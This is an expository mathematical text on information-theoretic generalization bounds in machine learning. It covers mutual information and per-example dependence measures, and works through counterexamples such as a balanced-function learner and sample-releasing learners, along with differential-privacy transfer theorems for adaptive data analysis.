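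On the rare samples, the learner with 2⁹⁹² options reveals almost a thousand bits, which is enough, in principle, to pick out a hypothesis with a gap of 0.1 on more than 30,000 examples. Mutual information does not distinguish between these two learners, so any bound that uses only I must hold for the worse one. A learner that could overfit on rare samples need not do so, but Bassily and colleagues construct one that does, with probability at least 1/m. The section on learnability describes it.

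The output of a randomized learner can have entropy far larger than the information I it contains about the sample. For example, a learner can add a long string of random digits to its hypothesis, which raises the entropy but adds no information about the sample. Bassily and colleagues handle this case with a lemma that follows from work by Harsha and colleagues and by Braverman and Garg. With this lemma, one can draw all the randomness as a variable Z before seeing the sample S, so that the hypothesis is a deterministic function of S and Z. On average over Z, the remaining entropy is at most I + log₂(I + 1) plus a constant, and the counting argument works as before.

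Another of their proofs uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which compares the distribution of the learner's output for the sample at hand with a reference distribution chosen in advance. Write D_S for the KL divergence between the two. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the gap, averaged over the learner's own randomness, is at most of order

√((D_S + log(m/δ))/m).

Here δ appears only inside a logarithm. If the reference distribution is the overall distribution of H, the average of D_S over samples is I(S;H). Since only this average is known, the proof uses Markov's inequality to replace D_S by I(S;H)/δ, which is the only step that introduces 1/δ. This step is unnecessary for a learner whose D_S is at most ten bits on every sample. A later section covers such conditions.

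### Adding the sign of the gap to the output

Bounding the average gap and dividing by t, as in Markov's inequality, would be an even simpler proof, except that positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average. *An Information-Theoretic Route from Generalization in Expectation to Generalization in Probability* (Alabdulmohsin, 2017), the published form of *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning*, avoids this problem by requiring the average gap to be small for every bounded loss at once.

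Suppose the learner also returned a label K, equal to +1 if the training error is above the true error by at least t, −1 if it is below by at least t, and 0 otherwise. The learner could not really do this, because nobody knows the true error, but the pair (H, K) only has to exist in the proof. Define a new loss for the pair:

- ℓ(Z, H) if K = +1;
- 1 − ℓ(Z, H) if K = −1;
- 0 if K = 0.

Replacing ℓ by 1 − ℓ reverses the sign of the gap, so the new loss has a gap of at least t whenever the original gap is large in either direction, and a gap of zero otherwise. The expected gap of the new loss is therefore at least t times the probability of a large gap.

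Since K has only three values, the pair reveals at most ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats more about the sample than H does alone. The bound on the expected gap from the previous section, applied to the pair, then shows that t times the probability is at most √((I + ln 3)/(2m)). Alabdulmohsin states this with a rounder constant, as Proposition 3:

P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ (1/t)·√((I(S;H) + 3)/(2m)), with I in nats.

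Alabdulmohsin's 2020 version has 2 in place of 3. Dividing Xu and Raginsky's bound on the average absolute gap by t also gives a bound of this form, with ln 2 as the constant.

Proposition 3 is usually the weaker bound. Comparing it with Theorem 8 requires converting bits to nats, so ten bits become 6.9 nats. For t = 0.1, Proposition 3 then gives 70% at 1,000 examples, 22% at 10,000 and 7% at 100,000, while Theorem 8 gives 58%, 5.5% and 0.55%. To guarantee a failure probability of 1%, Proposition 3 requires about five million examples, compared with 55,050 for Theorem 8, because its sample requirement grows with 1/δ² instead of 1/δ.

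Theorem 8 can give the larger bound only when both bounds are close to useless. At 612 examples, for instance, Proposition 3 gives 90% and Theorem 8 gives 98%. Theorem 8's bound is always smaller once it is below ln 2, or about 69%. If we keep the factor of 2.89 from its proof, it is smaller wherever it is below one.

So for a fixed t and a bounded amount of information, the probability of a large gap falls at least as fast as 1/m, and the 1/√m in Proposition 3 is not tight. It comes from averaging the size of the gap, which is typically of order 1/√m, when one could average its square, which is of order 1/m. Putting F = m(L_S(H) − L(H))² into the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives

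E[(L_S(H) − L(H))²] ≤ (I + ½ ln 2)/m, with I in nats,

and dividing by t² gives a bound on the probability that has the same form as Theorem 8. The 1/√m rate is therefore the right one for the expected gap but not for the probability of a large gap.

### The per-example version

Theorem 8 and Proposition 3 give no guarantee for a learner that copies a single real-valued example, because the learner's mutual information is infinite. Its J is at most 1/m, so a bound in terms of J would cover many more cases.

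Alabdulmohsin derives one by adding the same label K to the output. This time the proof has to limit how much K can increase J. Theorem 3 of the paper asserts that, for a K with k possible values, the J of the pair (H, K) is at most

(1 + k/2)·J + √(log k/(2m)),

where J is the value for H alone and the logarithm is natural. With k = 3, dividing by t gives Theorem 4:

P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ (5/(2t))·[J + √(log 9/(25m))].

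The square root is √(log 3/(2m)) with 5/2 factored out. Alabdulmohsin's 2020 version has 2 + k/2 in place of 1 + k/2, so its factor is 7/2.

As stated, Theorem 4 is useful mainly because it applies widely. For the average of 10,000 coin tosses and t = 0.1, it gives a bound of 0.17. The average reveals about 7.7 bits, so Proposition 3 gives 0.20 and Theorem 8 gives 0.044. For the learner that copies one real-valued example, Theorem 4 gives 0.08 at the same m and t, while the other two give no useful bound.

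The whole argument depends on the inequality for the pair (H, K). The corresponding step for mutual information holds because a label with three values adds at most ln 3 nats to the information the output gives about the whole sample. There is no such general rule for what a label adds about a single example once H is known. The next section tests the inequality and Theorem 4 on a learner whose output is independent of each individual training example.

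## A learner independent of every single example that still overfits

Theorem 4 bounds the probability of a large gap in terms of J alone. A small average gap doesn't rule out large gaps on individual runs, as the learner in Alabdulmohsin's Proposition 1 shows. The examples are points in [0,1] from a continuous distribution, and a fixed rule labels each point +1 or −1, with probability ½ each. The learner tosses a coin. On heads it returns a predictor that labels every training point correctly, and on tails one that labels every training point incorrectly. Everywhere else the predictor picks a label at random. Its true error is therefore ½, while its training error is 0 or 1, so the gap is −½ or +½ on every run and averages zero.

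This learner has J = 1, the largest possible value, because its predictor answers at random everywhere except on the training points, so its output reveals the sample. A different loss also reveals the overfitting. Anyone who knows the labeling rule can tell from H how the coin fell and can reverse the predictions after tails. The training error is then always 0 while the true error is still ½, so the average gap is no longer zero. Alabdulmohsin argues that the large J and the nonzero gap are connected, and that a learner with small J cannot behave this way.

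But the learner can avoid revealing its sample by drawing the random labels once, before it returns the predictor. The predictor then has a fixed value at every point, so the training points look like all the others.

### A balanced function

Let the examples be uniform on a set of N items, where N is even and at least 2m. The learner tosses a fair coin to get a bit b. It then picks f at random from the functions that equal b on every training example and equal 1 on exactly half of the N items. The loss of f on an item z is f(z).

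Every function the learner can return has a true error of ½. Its training error is b, which is 0 or 1, so the gap has size ½ on every run, for every m.

J depends on the distribution of a single training example given f. The items are interchangeable before the learner sees its sample, so for either value of b, f is equally likely to be any balanced function. Thus f is independent of b. Given f, the training examples therefore all lie in the half where f = 1 with probability ½, and otherwise all lie in the half where f = 0. Any given example is equally likely to be each of the N/2 items in that half. Each item therefore has probability ½ · 2/N = 1/N of being that example, the same as without f, so J = 0.

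The smallest interesting case has four items and two examples. Suppose f equals 1 on items 1 and 2. Then the samples (1,2), (2,1), (3,4) and (4,3) each have probability 3/16, and (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4) each have probability 1/16. Each example on its own is equally likely to be any of the four items. But a pair such as (1,3) never occurs, so f carries information about the two examples together.

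For m = 1,000, t = ½ and J = 0, Theorem 4 gives a probability of at most 0.047, but the true probability is 1. Larger samples make the contradiction worse, because the bound goes to zero while the true probability stays at 1.

The bounds that use information about the whole sample still hold for this learner. If f were independent of the sample, all m examples would fall in the same half with probability only 2^(1−m). They always do, so f must contain at least m − 1 bits of information about the sample, and only slightly more when N is large. With 999 bits, Theorem 8 of Bassily and colleagues gives a bound of about 2 and Proposition 3 gives 1.18, so neither rules out this learner.

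A single example can strongly influence the learner's output even when J is zero, although Alabdulmohsin interprets a small J as meaning that single examples have little influence. Suppose we keep 999 of the examples and replace the other one. If N is large, about half of the functions the learner could have returned are no longer possible, so its output distribution moves by about ½ in total variation. The learner is therefore far from differentially private. Computing J involves averaging over the other examples before comparing distributions, and in this case the averaging cancels the influence.

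### The step that fails

Theorem 4 relies on Theorem 3, which limits how much an added label K can increase J. If K = b for the balanced function, then given f and b, each training example is uniform on one half of the items, which is a total variation distance of ½ from uniform on all of them. This one bit raises J from 0 to ½. When H alone has J = 0, only the square-root term of Theorem 3 remains, and it equals 0.019 for m = 1,000 and a label with two values.

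Alabdulmohsin's proof starts with the easier case where the learner picks H without looking at the sample and only K depends on it. The examples are then still independent given H, and K, a label with few values, cannot carry much information about a typical example. This gives the square-root term. The proof then treats the conditional distribution of K given one example and H as arbitrary, and reuses the bound for an H that does depend on the sample.

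In the easier situation, though, that distribution comes from averaging over the other m − 1 independent examples, which limits how strongly K can depend on any one of them. If f is fixed in advance, about half of the examples will have f = 1 and half f = 0, so no single bit can match f on all of them. But when the learner chooses f to be constant on the sample, the bit b matches f on every example, so any one example determines K completely.

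The abstract of Alabdulmohsin's published version still makes the claim. The 2020 article has a larger multiplier on J, but this makes no difference when J is zero. No proof could establish either theorem for a fixed distribution of examples, because the balanced function is a counterexample to their inequalities.

### The worst case over distributions

Theorem 4 has a second, weaker form that replaces J with the largest J over all distributions of examples. Alabdulmohsin originally defined uniform generalization this way, requiring J to go to zero for a fixed learner whatever distribution the examples come from.

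The balanced function does not refute this form. Suppose N is in the billions and m = 1,000, but the examples come from only 30,000 of the items. The learner makes f equal to b on its training examples, and f is essentially random on the rest. So f equals b on about 51.6% of the 30,000 items, where chance would give 50%, give or take 0.3%. Anyone who knows which 30,000 items are in use can identify b as the more common value of f on them. f takes that value on every training example, so J is about 0.48.

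A similar construction works against any learner that often has a large gap. We draw a list of n examples from the original distribution, then pick the learner's m training examples at random from it. If n = cm² for a large c, the learner probably never gets the same entry twice, and in that case it behaves as it does on the original distribution. If its gap is g, its training examples shift the average loss over the list by mg/n. The other entries add noise of at most about 1/(2√n), so the shift is at least about 2g/√c times the noise.

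We can therefore predict the sign of the gap slightly better than chance by comparing the list's average loss with the true error. The advantage is of order |g|/√c. The probability of a repeated pick is at most 1/(2c), which is smaller than this advantage when c is large. We can then use the predicted sign to decide whether to replace the loss ℓ by 1 − ℓ, much as in the proof of Theorem 4. This gives a loss with a nonzero expected gap, so J cannot be close to zero for every such list.

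Working through the constants, if J is at most ε under every distribution, then

P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ C·(√ε + 1/m)/t²

for some constant C. So uniform generalization over all distributions does imply generalization in probability, as Alabdulmohsin claimed. This argument gives a dependence on √ε, however, and leaves open whether the linear dependence in Theorem 4 is correct.

Alabdulmohsin's 2020 article defines uniform generalization for one distribution at a time and uses a separate quantity, the learning capacity, for the worst case over distributions. The implication is false under this definition of uniform generalization.

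### Information about pairs

Harutyunyan and colleagues use a different construction to prove the limits of per-example information. The examples are random strings of d bits, and the sample size m is a power of two. Each hypothesis divides all 2ᵈ strings into groups of m. The learner picks at random among the hypotheses that have its sample as one of the groups, or among all hypotheses if the sample contains a repeated string. The loss on a string is 1 if the strings in its group contain an odd number of ones in total, and 0 otherwise.

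All the training strings are in the same group, so they have the same loss and the training error is 0 or 1. The true error is an average over a huge number of groups, so it is close to ½. The output is independent of each single example because every string belongs to exactly one group and nothing in the division shows which group was the sample. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least ¼ with probability at least ½. As d grows, the gap approaches ½ on almost every sample.

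The division and any one training string together determine the whole sample, so this construction's output reveals roughly (m − 1)d bits about the sample, compared with about m − 1 bits for the balanced function.

Harutyunyan and colleagues mention bounds that use other measures of dependence on a single example, such as the Wasserstein distance and Jensen–Shannon information. All of these measures are zero when the output is independent of the example, so none of them can bound the squared gap or the gap in a single draw.

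Information about pairs is enough, however. The gap is an average of terms that each involve one example, so its expectation depends only on the joint laws of H with single examples. The squared gap also contains products of two such terms, which can have a nonzero average even when H is independent of each example. For losses in [0,1], the paper proves

E[(L_S(H) − L(H))²] ≤ 1/m + (1/m²) Σ_{i≠k} √(2·I(H; Zᵢ, Zₖ)), with I in nats.

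To prove this, they expand the square. The m terms that involve only one example contribute at most 1/m. For two different examples, the product

(ℓ(Zᵢ, H) − L(H)) · (ℓ(Zₖ, H) − L(H))

lies between −1 and 1, and would average zero if H were independent of the pair. By the Donsker–Varadhan argument, the dependence between H and the pair can move this average by at most √(2·I(H; Zᵢ, Zₖ)).

With the balanced function, any two training examples lie in the same half, so f reveals roughly one bit about each pair. At m = 1,000 the bound is 1.18, while the true squared gap is ¼. Dividing the bound by t² bounds the probability of a gap of at least t, which would replace Theorem 4 for learners that reveal little about pairs.

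The pairwise bound is weak for ordinary learners. For the earlier learner that predicts the more common side of a coin, the choice after m = 10,001 tosses has about 2/(πm) nats of mutual information with each pair of tosses. The pairwise bound on the expected squared gap is then 0.011, while the whole-sample bound is 0.0001 and the true value is 0.000025. With t = 0.1, the pairwise bound on the probability of a large gap is above one, while the whole-sample bound is about 1%. Most of this loss comes from the square root. Harutyunyan and colleagues extend the bound to larger groups of examples, but even when the group is the whole sample, their bound contains √(I/m) where the best known bound has I/m. They leave the improvement to future work.

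They also consider conditional mutual information (CMI), which is based on m pairs of candidate examples. If we see f and only one pair, we cannot tell which of the two candidates the learner trained on, but we often can if we see all the pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the balanced function equals b on all 1,000 training examples and on about half of the other candidates. About 1,500 of the 2,000 candidates therefore have the value b, so we can recognize b as the more common value. In roughly half of the pairs the two candidates have different values, and the one with the value b is the training example. This is the same effect as with the list of 30,000 items. A bound on the squared gap that uses single selections is therefore possible if the information is conditional on all the candidates.

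### Larger blocks

Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, divide the training sample into blocks S₁, S₂, … of equal size. For losses in [0,1], one of their bounds on the expected gap is

√((1/(2m)) Σⱼ I(Sⱼ;H)), with I in nats,

if the reference distribution is the overall distribution of H. With a single block, this is the standard whole-sample bound.

They then ask whether information about blocks could give a probability bound that grows only with log(1/δ), as VC bounds do. Harutyunyan and colleagues' theorem does not settle this for blocks of two or more examples. Frey and colleagues show that the answer is no whenever the block size is a vanishing fraction of m.

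In their construction, the m training examples are drawn uniformly from about 3m·ln m items. The learner usually returns a hypothesis with zero loss everywhere. But if the first block of examples belongs to a certain set of probability 1/(m ln m), it returns a hypothesis with loss 0 on the training examples in the other blocks and loss 1 on every other item. With 10,000 examples in blocks of 100, this happens about once in 92,000 runs, and the true error then exceeds the training error by at least 0.95. Their bound on the expected gap still falls as 1/√m.

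This failure is more serious than the factor of 1/δ in the whole-sample bounds. A PAC-Bayes bound avoids that factor by using the divergence for the sample at hand, but this doesn't work with small blocks. Even on the rare samples where the learner overfits, the divergences for the separate blocks add up to only about log m. Dividing by m gives a number close to zero, while the gap is close to one. The first block shows that the learner is overfitting but not which examples it has memorized, and each of the other blocks shows very little by itself.

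### When the gap has only one sign

The balanced function and the construction of Harutyunyan and colleagues both depend on cancellation. When J = 0, the expected gap is zero for every bounded loss, so a learner with large gaps must have positive and negative ones that balance. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that training error rarely exceeds true error in practice. If it never does, the average size of the gap is the size of the average gap, which is at most J, and Markov's inequality gives

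P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ J/t.

The same holds if the training error is never below the true error. This bound is better than the one in Theorem 4 because it has no factor of 5/2 and no 1/√m term. A version of the balanced-function learner that always sets b = 0 shows the difference. Its training error is always 0, each training example is uniform on the half where f = 0, and J is ½. For t = ½, the bound equals the true probability, which is 1.

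Alabdulmohsin uses a similar argument for learners that always minimize the training error. The true error of such a learner exceeds that of the best hypothesis in its class by t or more with probability at most J/t. The proof uses only the bound on the expected gap and the fact that this excess is never negative, so the failure of Theorem 3 doesn't affect it.

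## Releasing part of the training sample with small probability

When the gap never changes sign, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a gap of at least t to J/t. Alabdulmohsin's Theorem 5 gives a learner that reaches this value exactly, and he presents it as proof that Theorem 4 is tight. Theorem 4 is false for a fixed distribution, since the balanced function has J = 0 and a large gap on every run. But the proof of Theorem 5 doesn't rely on Theorem 4, so it still sets a lower limit on any correct bound in terms of J.

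### The learner

The examples are drawn from a continuous distribution on [0,1], so no two are equal. Let t be a rational number between 0 and 1, and let m be a sample size for which k = tm is a whole number. With probability q, independently of the sample, the learner returns k of its training examples, picked at random without replacement. Otherwise it returns the empty set. The loss ℓ(z, H) is 1 if z belongs to the returned set H, and 0 otherwise.

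After a release, k of the m training examples have loss 1, so the training error is k/m = t. A fresh example has probability zero of matching any of the k released numbers, so the true error is 0 and the gap is t. When the learner returns the empty set, both errors are 0. Therefore

P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| = t) = q.

To find J, pick one training example Ẑ at random and ask what H reveals about it. Suppose the learner has released a set H. With probability k/m = t, Ẑ is one of the released examples, and is equally likely to be any of them. With probability 1 − t it is one of the others, which are independent of the released ones and still follow the original distribution P. The law of Ẑ given H is therefore the mixture

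t·U_H + (1 − t)·P,

where U_H is the uniform distribution on the released set. Its total variation distance from P is t times the distance between U_H and P. That distance is 1, because U_H puts all its probability on H and P puts none there. So a release contributes a distance of t. An empty output reveals nothing about Ẑ and contributes 0. J is the average over outputs:

J = q·t + (1 − q)·0 = tq.

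Dividing by t gives q = J/t, which is the theorem.

Alabdulmohsin's Lemma 1 covers the case where the learner always releases k examples, and gives J = k/m. His proof uses the mixture to show that J is at most k/m, and the loss above to show that J is at least k/m, since J is at least as large as the expected gap for any loss and this loss has an expected gap of k/m. Releasing a single example gives J = 1/m, the value for the learner that copies one real-valued example, and releasing all m gives J = 1.

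In this construction the training error is higher than the true error, the reverse of ordinary overfitting. Replacing ℓ by 1 − ℓ reverses the sign of the gap between them and changes nothing else. The learner then behaves like a classifier that is wrong everywhere except on the examples it memorized. After a release, its training error is 1 − t and its true error is 1.

### The same J at different gap sizes

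Let m = 1,000, t = 0.1 and q = 0.01. Then J is 0.001. With probability 0.01, the learner releases 100 of its 1,000 examples and the gap is 0.1. For a hypothesis fixed in advance, the probability of such a gap is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

A learner with the same J could also release more examples less often, or fewer examples more often. All the learners in this table have m = 1,000 and J = 0.001:

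| Gap t | Examples released | Probability of the gap | Bound stated in Theorem 4 | Hoeffding bound for a fixed hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.002 | 0.052 | about 10⁻²¹⁷ |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | above 1 | above 1 |

The difference from a fixed hypothesis is very large for large generalization gaps and disappears for small ones. With 1,000 examples, the training error of a fixed hypothesis can easily differ from its true error by 0.01 by chance, so a gap of that size is not evidence of overfitting.

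Each row describes a different learner, because Theorem 5 allows the learner to depend on t. No single learner can have probability J/t at every t, since its average gap would then exceed J. But a single learner can come fairly close if, for every j from 1 to m, it releases at least j examples with probability c/j, for some constant c ≤ 1. Its J is c(1 + ½ + … + 1/m)/m, and it has a gap of at least t with probability c/(tm) whenever tm is a whole number. For m = 1,000 this probability is J/(7.5t), which is smaller than J/t by a factor of 7.5, and this factor grows only as log m.

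### Why small J cannot give exponential decay

If a bound f(J, t, m) on the probability of a large gap holds for every learner and every distribution, then f must be at least J/t whenever J ≤ t and tm is a whole number. This rules out a bound like (J/t)², which equals 0.0001 in the main example, where the true probability is 0.01. It also rules out any bound that multiplies J by a factor that falls exponentially in m.

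So J/t is both the upper and the lower bound for learners whose gap never changes sign. Markov's inequality is exact here because the gap takes only the values 0 and t.

The example also shows that a stronger form of stability does not help. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, call a learner ε-TV stable if replacing any one example, in any sample, moves its output distribution by at most ε in total variation. Here a replacement matters only if the learner releases the example in question, which has probability qk/m = tq. So the learner is tq-TV stable, and the probability of a large gap is again the stability parameter divided by t. (The same paper contains a private algorithm that inspired Theorem 5, along with an example from work on learnability by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.)

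TV stability holds for every sample, and J is at most the stability parameter, so the releasing learner has J ≤ tq under every distribution of examples. The same bound therefore holds for the largest J over all distributions, which the weaker form of Theorem 4 uses. If that largest value is ε, the argument in the previous section gives an upper limit of order (√ε + 1/m)/t², while the releasing learner reaches ε/t. For a fixed t and large m, the correct dependence is therefore between ε and √ε. At ε = 0.001 these differ by a factor of about 30, ignoring constants.

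### Nothing ties q to the sample size

Because q is arbitrary, Theorem 5 does not show that typical learners fail with probability of order 1/√m, even though Alabdulmohsin gives 1/√m as the typical order of J.

If q stays at 0.01, the probability of a large gap is still 1% with a million examples, but J doesn't fall either. The learner then generalizes uniformly only in the sense that its expected gap is at most tq for every loss. J goes to zero only if q shrinks as m grows. With q = 1/√m, J is t/√m and the failure probability is 1/√m. With q = 2⁻ᵐ, both decay exponentially. The failure probability falls at whatever rate is chosen for J, and the construction gives no reason to expect one rate over another.

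So J of order 1/√m is compatible with a failure probability of order 1/√m, but also with a far smaller one. The learner that returns the average of 1,000 fair coin tosses has J = 0.0126. For any loss in [0,1], its gap is at most the distance between the average and ½, which reaches 0.1 with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A learner that releases 100 of its 1,000 examples with probability 0.126 has the same J but fails on about one run in eight. J averages over outputs, so it can be the same whether most outputs reveal a little about a typical example, as with the coin learner, or one output in eight reveals a lot and the rest reveal nothing, as with the releasing learner.

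The releasing learner's failures are easy to notice, because on a bad run it outputs a hundred training examples instead of an empty set. A guarantee that takes the actual output into account could therefore be much stronger than one based on J, which has the same value on good and bad runs.

### Is the 1/√m term necessary?

Theorem 4 states a bound with two parts:

(5/(2t))·J + (1/t)·√(log 3/(2m)).

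According to Alabdulmohsin, the bound is tight up to constant factors because its second part vanishes as m grows and doesn't depend on the learner. But in the main example, with m = 1,000, that part is still most of the bound: it is 0.234, while the part with J is 0.025. Their sum is about 0.26, or about 26 times the true probability of 0.01.

If t and q stay fixed, the two parts become equal only near m = 88,000, where the stated bound is 0.05, five times the true probability. As m increases further, the bound approaches 0.025, or 2.5 times the true probability (3.5 times with the constant in the 2020 version). So the upper and lower values agree up to a constant once J is at least of order 1/√m.

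They do not agree for smaller J. With m = 10,000, t = 0.1 and q = 0.0001, the stated bound is 0.074, more than 700 times the true probability, and the ratio keeps growing if q falls as 1/m. Even at the supposedly typical size of J, the additive part makes up more than 40% of the stated bound for the average of fair coin tosses.

Theorem 5 gives no evidence that a 1/√m term is necessary, since its learner fails with probability exactly J/t. Some additional term is necessary if the gap can take both signs, because a fixed hypothesis has J = 0 and still has a nonzero gap on most samples. However, Hoeffding's inequality shows that an exponentially small term is enough for a fixed hypothesis. For the balanced function, no term that vanishes with m is large enough, so neither example singles out 1/√m as the correct rate.

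The term comes from the label K that the proof adds to the output. A measure of dependence on the whole sample can avoid the term. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses one such measure, approximate max-information. If a learner has β-approximate max-information of b bits, the probability of any event is at most 2ᵇ times its probability when S and H are independent, plus β.

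The releasing learner satisfies this with b = 0 and β = q, because it returns the empty set regardless of the sample except when it releases data. If S and H were independent, the released numbers would almost surely not appear in S, and the gap would be zero. The bound is therefore 0 + q, which equals the true probability.

### Mutual information

The construction does not show how tight the mutual-information bounds are. Because the examples are real numbers, I(S;H) is infinite for every release probability q above zero, so Theorem 8 of *Learners that Use Little Information* gives no bound.

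I(S;H) becomes finite if we replace the interval with a million equally likely items. With m = 1,000 and k = 100, a released set reveals about 1,000 bits about the sample. It would reveal nearly 1,500 bits if the sample determined which examples the learner released, but the learner chooses them at random. A release happens on 1% of runs, so I(S;H) is about 10 bits. The gap after a release is just below 0.1, because a fresh example has a one in 10,000 chance of being in the released set. Theorem 8 bounds the probability of a gap this large by about 0.6, while the true probability is 0.01. The bound is correct but far from tight here, so testing it properly requires a different learner.

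Conditional mutual information (CMI) stays finite even with real-valued examples. Given the m pairs of candidate examples, anyone who sees a released number can tell which member of its pair the learner trained on, but learns nothing about the other pairs. A release therefore reveals exactly k bits, and the average is qk, or 1 bit in the main example. The standard bound on the expected gap, which Harutyunyan and colleagues quote from Steinke and Zakynthinou, is √(2·CMI/m), with CMI in nats. In the main example, the bound is 0.037 and the true expected gap is 0.001.

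The failure probability, however, is q = CMI/(tm), with CMI in bits. Any upper bound in terms of CMI, t and m on the probability of a large gap must be at least q, so small CMI can't guarantee that this probability decays exponentially either.

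## A differentially private algorithm that overfits with a probability set by δ_DP

The learner that releases part of its sample is a simplified version of an algorithm in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues study how well differential privacy prevents overfitting when an analyst makes many queries to one dataset. They prove that a private algorithm overfits by t or more with probability at most on the order of δ_DP/t, if t is large enough compared with ε_DP. Their algorithm shows that this bound is tight up to a constant factor.

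### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In adaptive data analysis, each question an analyst asks of a dataset may depend on the answers to earlier ones. This happens when a researcher uses the same data to select variables and then fit a model, or when several groups publish papers on a shared dataset. Standard statistical guarantees assume that the analyst fixed every question before seeing any data.

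A question here is a function q that gives each example a value between 0 and 1, such as whether a patient has a disease. The analyst wants the average of q over the population but has only its average over the m examples. So q corresponds to a hypothesis, its sample average to the training error, and its population average to the true error.

Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describes an analyst who wants to predict a yes-or-no label from k yes-or-no features. The analyst asks how often each feature agrees with the label, keeps those that agree more than half the time, and then asks how often a majority vote among them is right. Suppose that the features and labels are all independent coin tosses, so every rule is right half the time. On 1,000 examples, the vote will still look right about 57% of the time with 100 features and 71% of the time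 with 1,000. (Smith gives slightly lower figures, 55% and 67%.)

The largest error of the sample averages is of order √(log k/m) for k questions fixed in advance, but it can reach √(k/m) for adaptive questions. Using a fresh part of the sample for each question does not help much, because each part has only m/k examples. Adding Gaussian noise of size about k^(1/4)/√m to every answer reduces the error to roughly that size. For 10,000 questions, this is ten times smaller than √(k/m).

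Noise can make the answers more accurate because it makes them private, and privacy has two useful properties:

- Anything that someone computes from a private output, without going back to the data, is just as private.
- A sequence of k private algorithms is still private, even if the analyst chooses each one after seeing the earlier outputs. Its ε_DP is larger by a factor of about √k and its δ_DP by a factor of about k.

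The full record of questions and answers is therefore a private output, and so is any new question that the analyst bases on it.

A question that comes from a private algorithm cannot overfit much on average. To see why, replace the i-th example with a fresh one before running the algorithm. Privacy limits how much this changes the distribution of q, so the average of q(Zᵢ) changes by at most e^(ε_DP) − 1 + δ_DP. But Zᵢ is no longer in the sample, so the average of q(Zᵢ) is now the average true error. Hence

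|E[L_S(H) − L(H)]| ≤ e^(ε_DP) − 1 + δ_DP.

This holds however the analyst uses the output, so J obeys the same bound.

### The transfer theorem

The main result of Bassily, Nissim and colleagues turns this bound on the average into a bound on the probability of a large error. Suppose that an algorithm answers k adaptive questions and meets two conditions:

- On every sample, all its answers are within t of the sample averages, except with probability tδ over its own randomness.
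- The record of questions and answers is (t, tδ)-differentially private.

Then all k answers are within order t of the population averages, except with probability of order δ.

The paper also gives explicit constants for guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with a failure probability of 1%. The algorithm needs ε_DP = 0.0016 and δ_DP = 0.00003, and its answers must be within 0.0125 of the sample averages, except with probability 0.00006.

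These requirements do not depend on the number of questions k, although answering more questions privately takes more data. About √k/t² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier transfer theorem by Dwork and colleagues required δ_DP to be roughly (δ/k)^(1/t). For t = 0.1, δ = 1% and 100 questions, that is 10⁻⁴⁰, whereas tδ is 0.001.

### The monitor

Suppose, for contradiction, that in a single run some answer is wrong by more than t with probability above δ. Imagine a monitor that takes about 1/δ independent samples, runs the whole exchange between analyst and algorithm on each, and outputs the question with the least accurate answer and the index of its sample. The monitor requires the population averages, so it is purely a thought experiment.

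With about 1/δ runs, at least one is bad with probability at least ½. After allowing for the small errors on the samples, the monitor's query has an average gap of at least t/4.

However, the monitor is as private as a single run, because changing one example affects only one of the runs. For an algorithm that receives T samples and outputs a question and a sample number, the average gap is at most of order

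e^(ε_DP) − 1 + T·δ_DP.

With T = 1/δ and the constants above, this comes to at most t/8, which contradicts the t/4.

The factor T multiplies δ_DP but not the term with ε_DP. The monitor picks only one sample, so its probabilities of picking each sample add up to one, and changing each of them by a factor e^(ε_DP) changes the overall result by the same factor. The additive δ_DP enters once for each sample. If we knew only that changing one example had a small effect in total variation, the entire bound would grow with T. The algorithm would then need an ε_DP of order tδ, which would require many more samples, because the required sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε_DP but only with a power of log(1/δ_DP).

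An earlier version of this work, *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Smith and colleagues, 2015), applied a monitor to only one run. This showed that all the answers were accurate with constant probability. To make failures rarer, the algorithm had to split its data into about log(1/δ) parts and move to a new part after each bad answer.

The later paper also uses a monitor to prove Theorem 7.2, which applies to any private algorithm that outputs a question, whether or not it gives accurate answers. If ε_DP is below 1/3, δ_DP is below ε_DP/4 and m is at least ln(4ε_DP/δ_DP)/ε_DP², then

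P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ 18ε_DP) < δ_DP/ε_DP.

An algorithm that is private with given parameters is also private with larger ones. We can therefore raise ε_DP to t/18, and raise δ_DP if the sample is too small for the theorem. For any t ≥ 18ε_DP this gives

P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ 18δ_DP/t + 4exp(−mt²/324),

whenever the right-hand side is below ¼. The exponential term vanishes as m grows, but 18δ_DP/t stays the same.

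### Releasing the sample in blocks

Lemma 7.4 of the paper shows that a term of order δ_DP/t is necessary. The examples are uniform on [0,1], and both 1/t and tm are whole numbers. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the sample into 1/t blocks of tm examples each.
2. For each block separately, release the whole block with probability δ_DP, and otherwise release nothing from it.
3. Output the question q that equals 1 on every released number and 0 everywhere else.

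As with the earlier releasing learner, the population average of q is 0, and each released block adds t to the sample average. The gap is therefore at least t whenever the algorithm releases any block, which has probability

1 − (1 − δ_DP)^(1/t) ≥ δ_DP/(2t).

When δ_DP is much smaller than t, this probability is close to δ_DP/t.

With m = 1,000, t = 0.1 and δ_DP = 0.001, there are ten blocks of 100 examples. The probability of a gap of at least 0.1 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.00996. (The simpler expression in the lemma guarantees only 0.005.)

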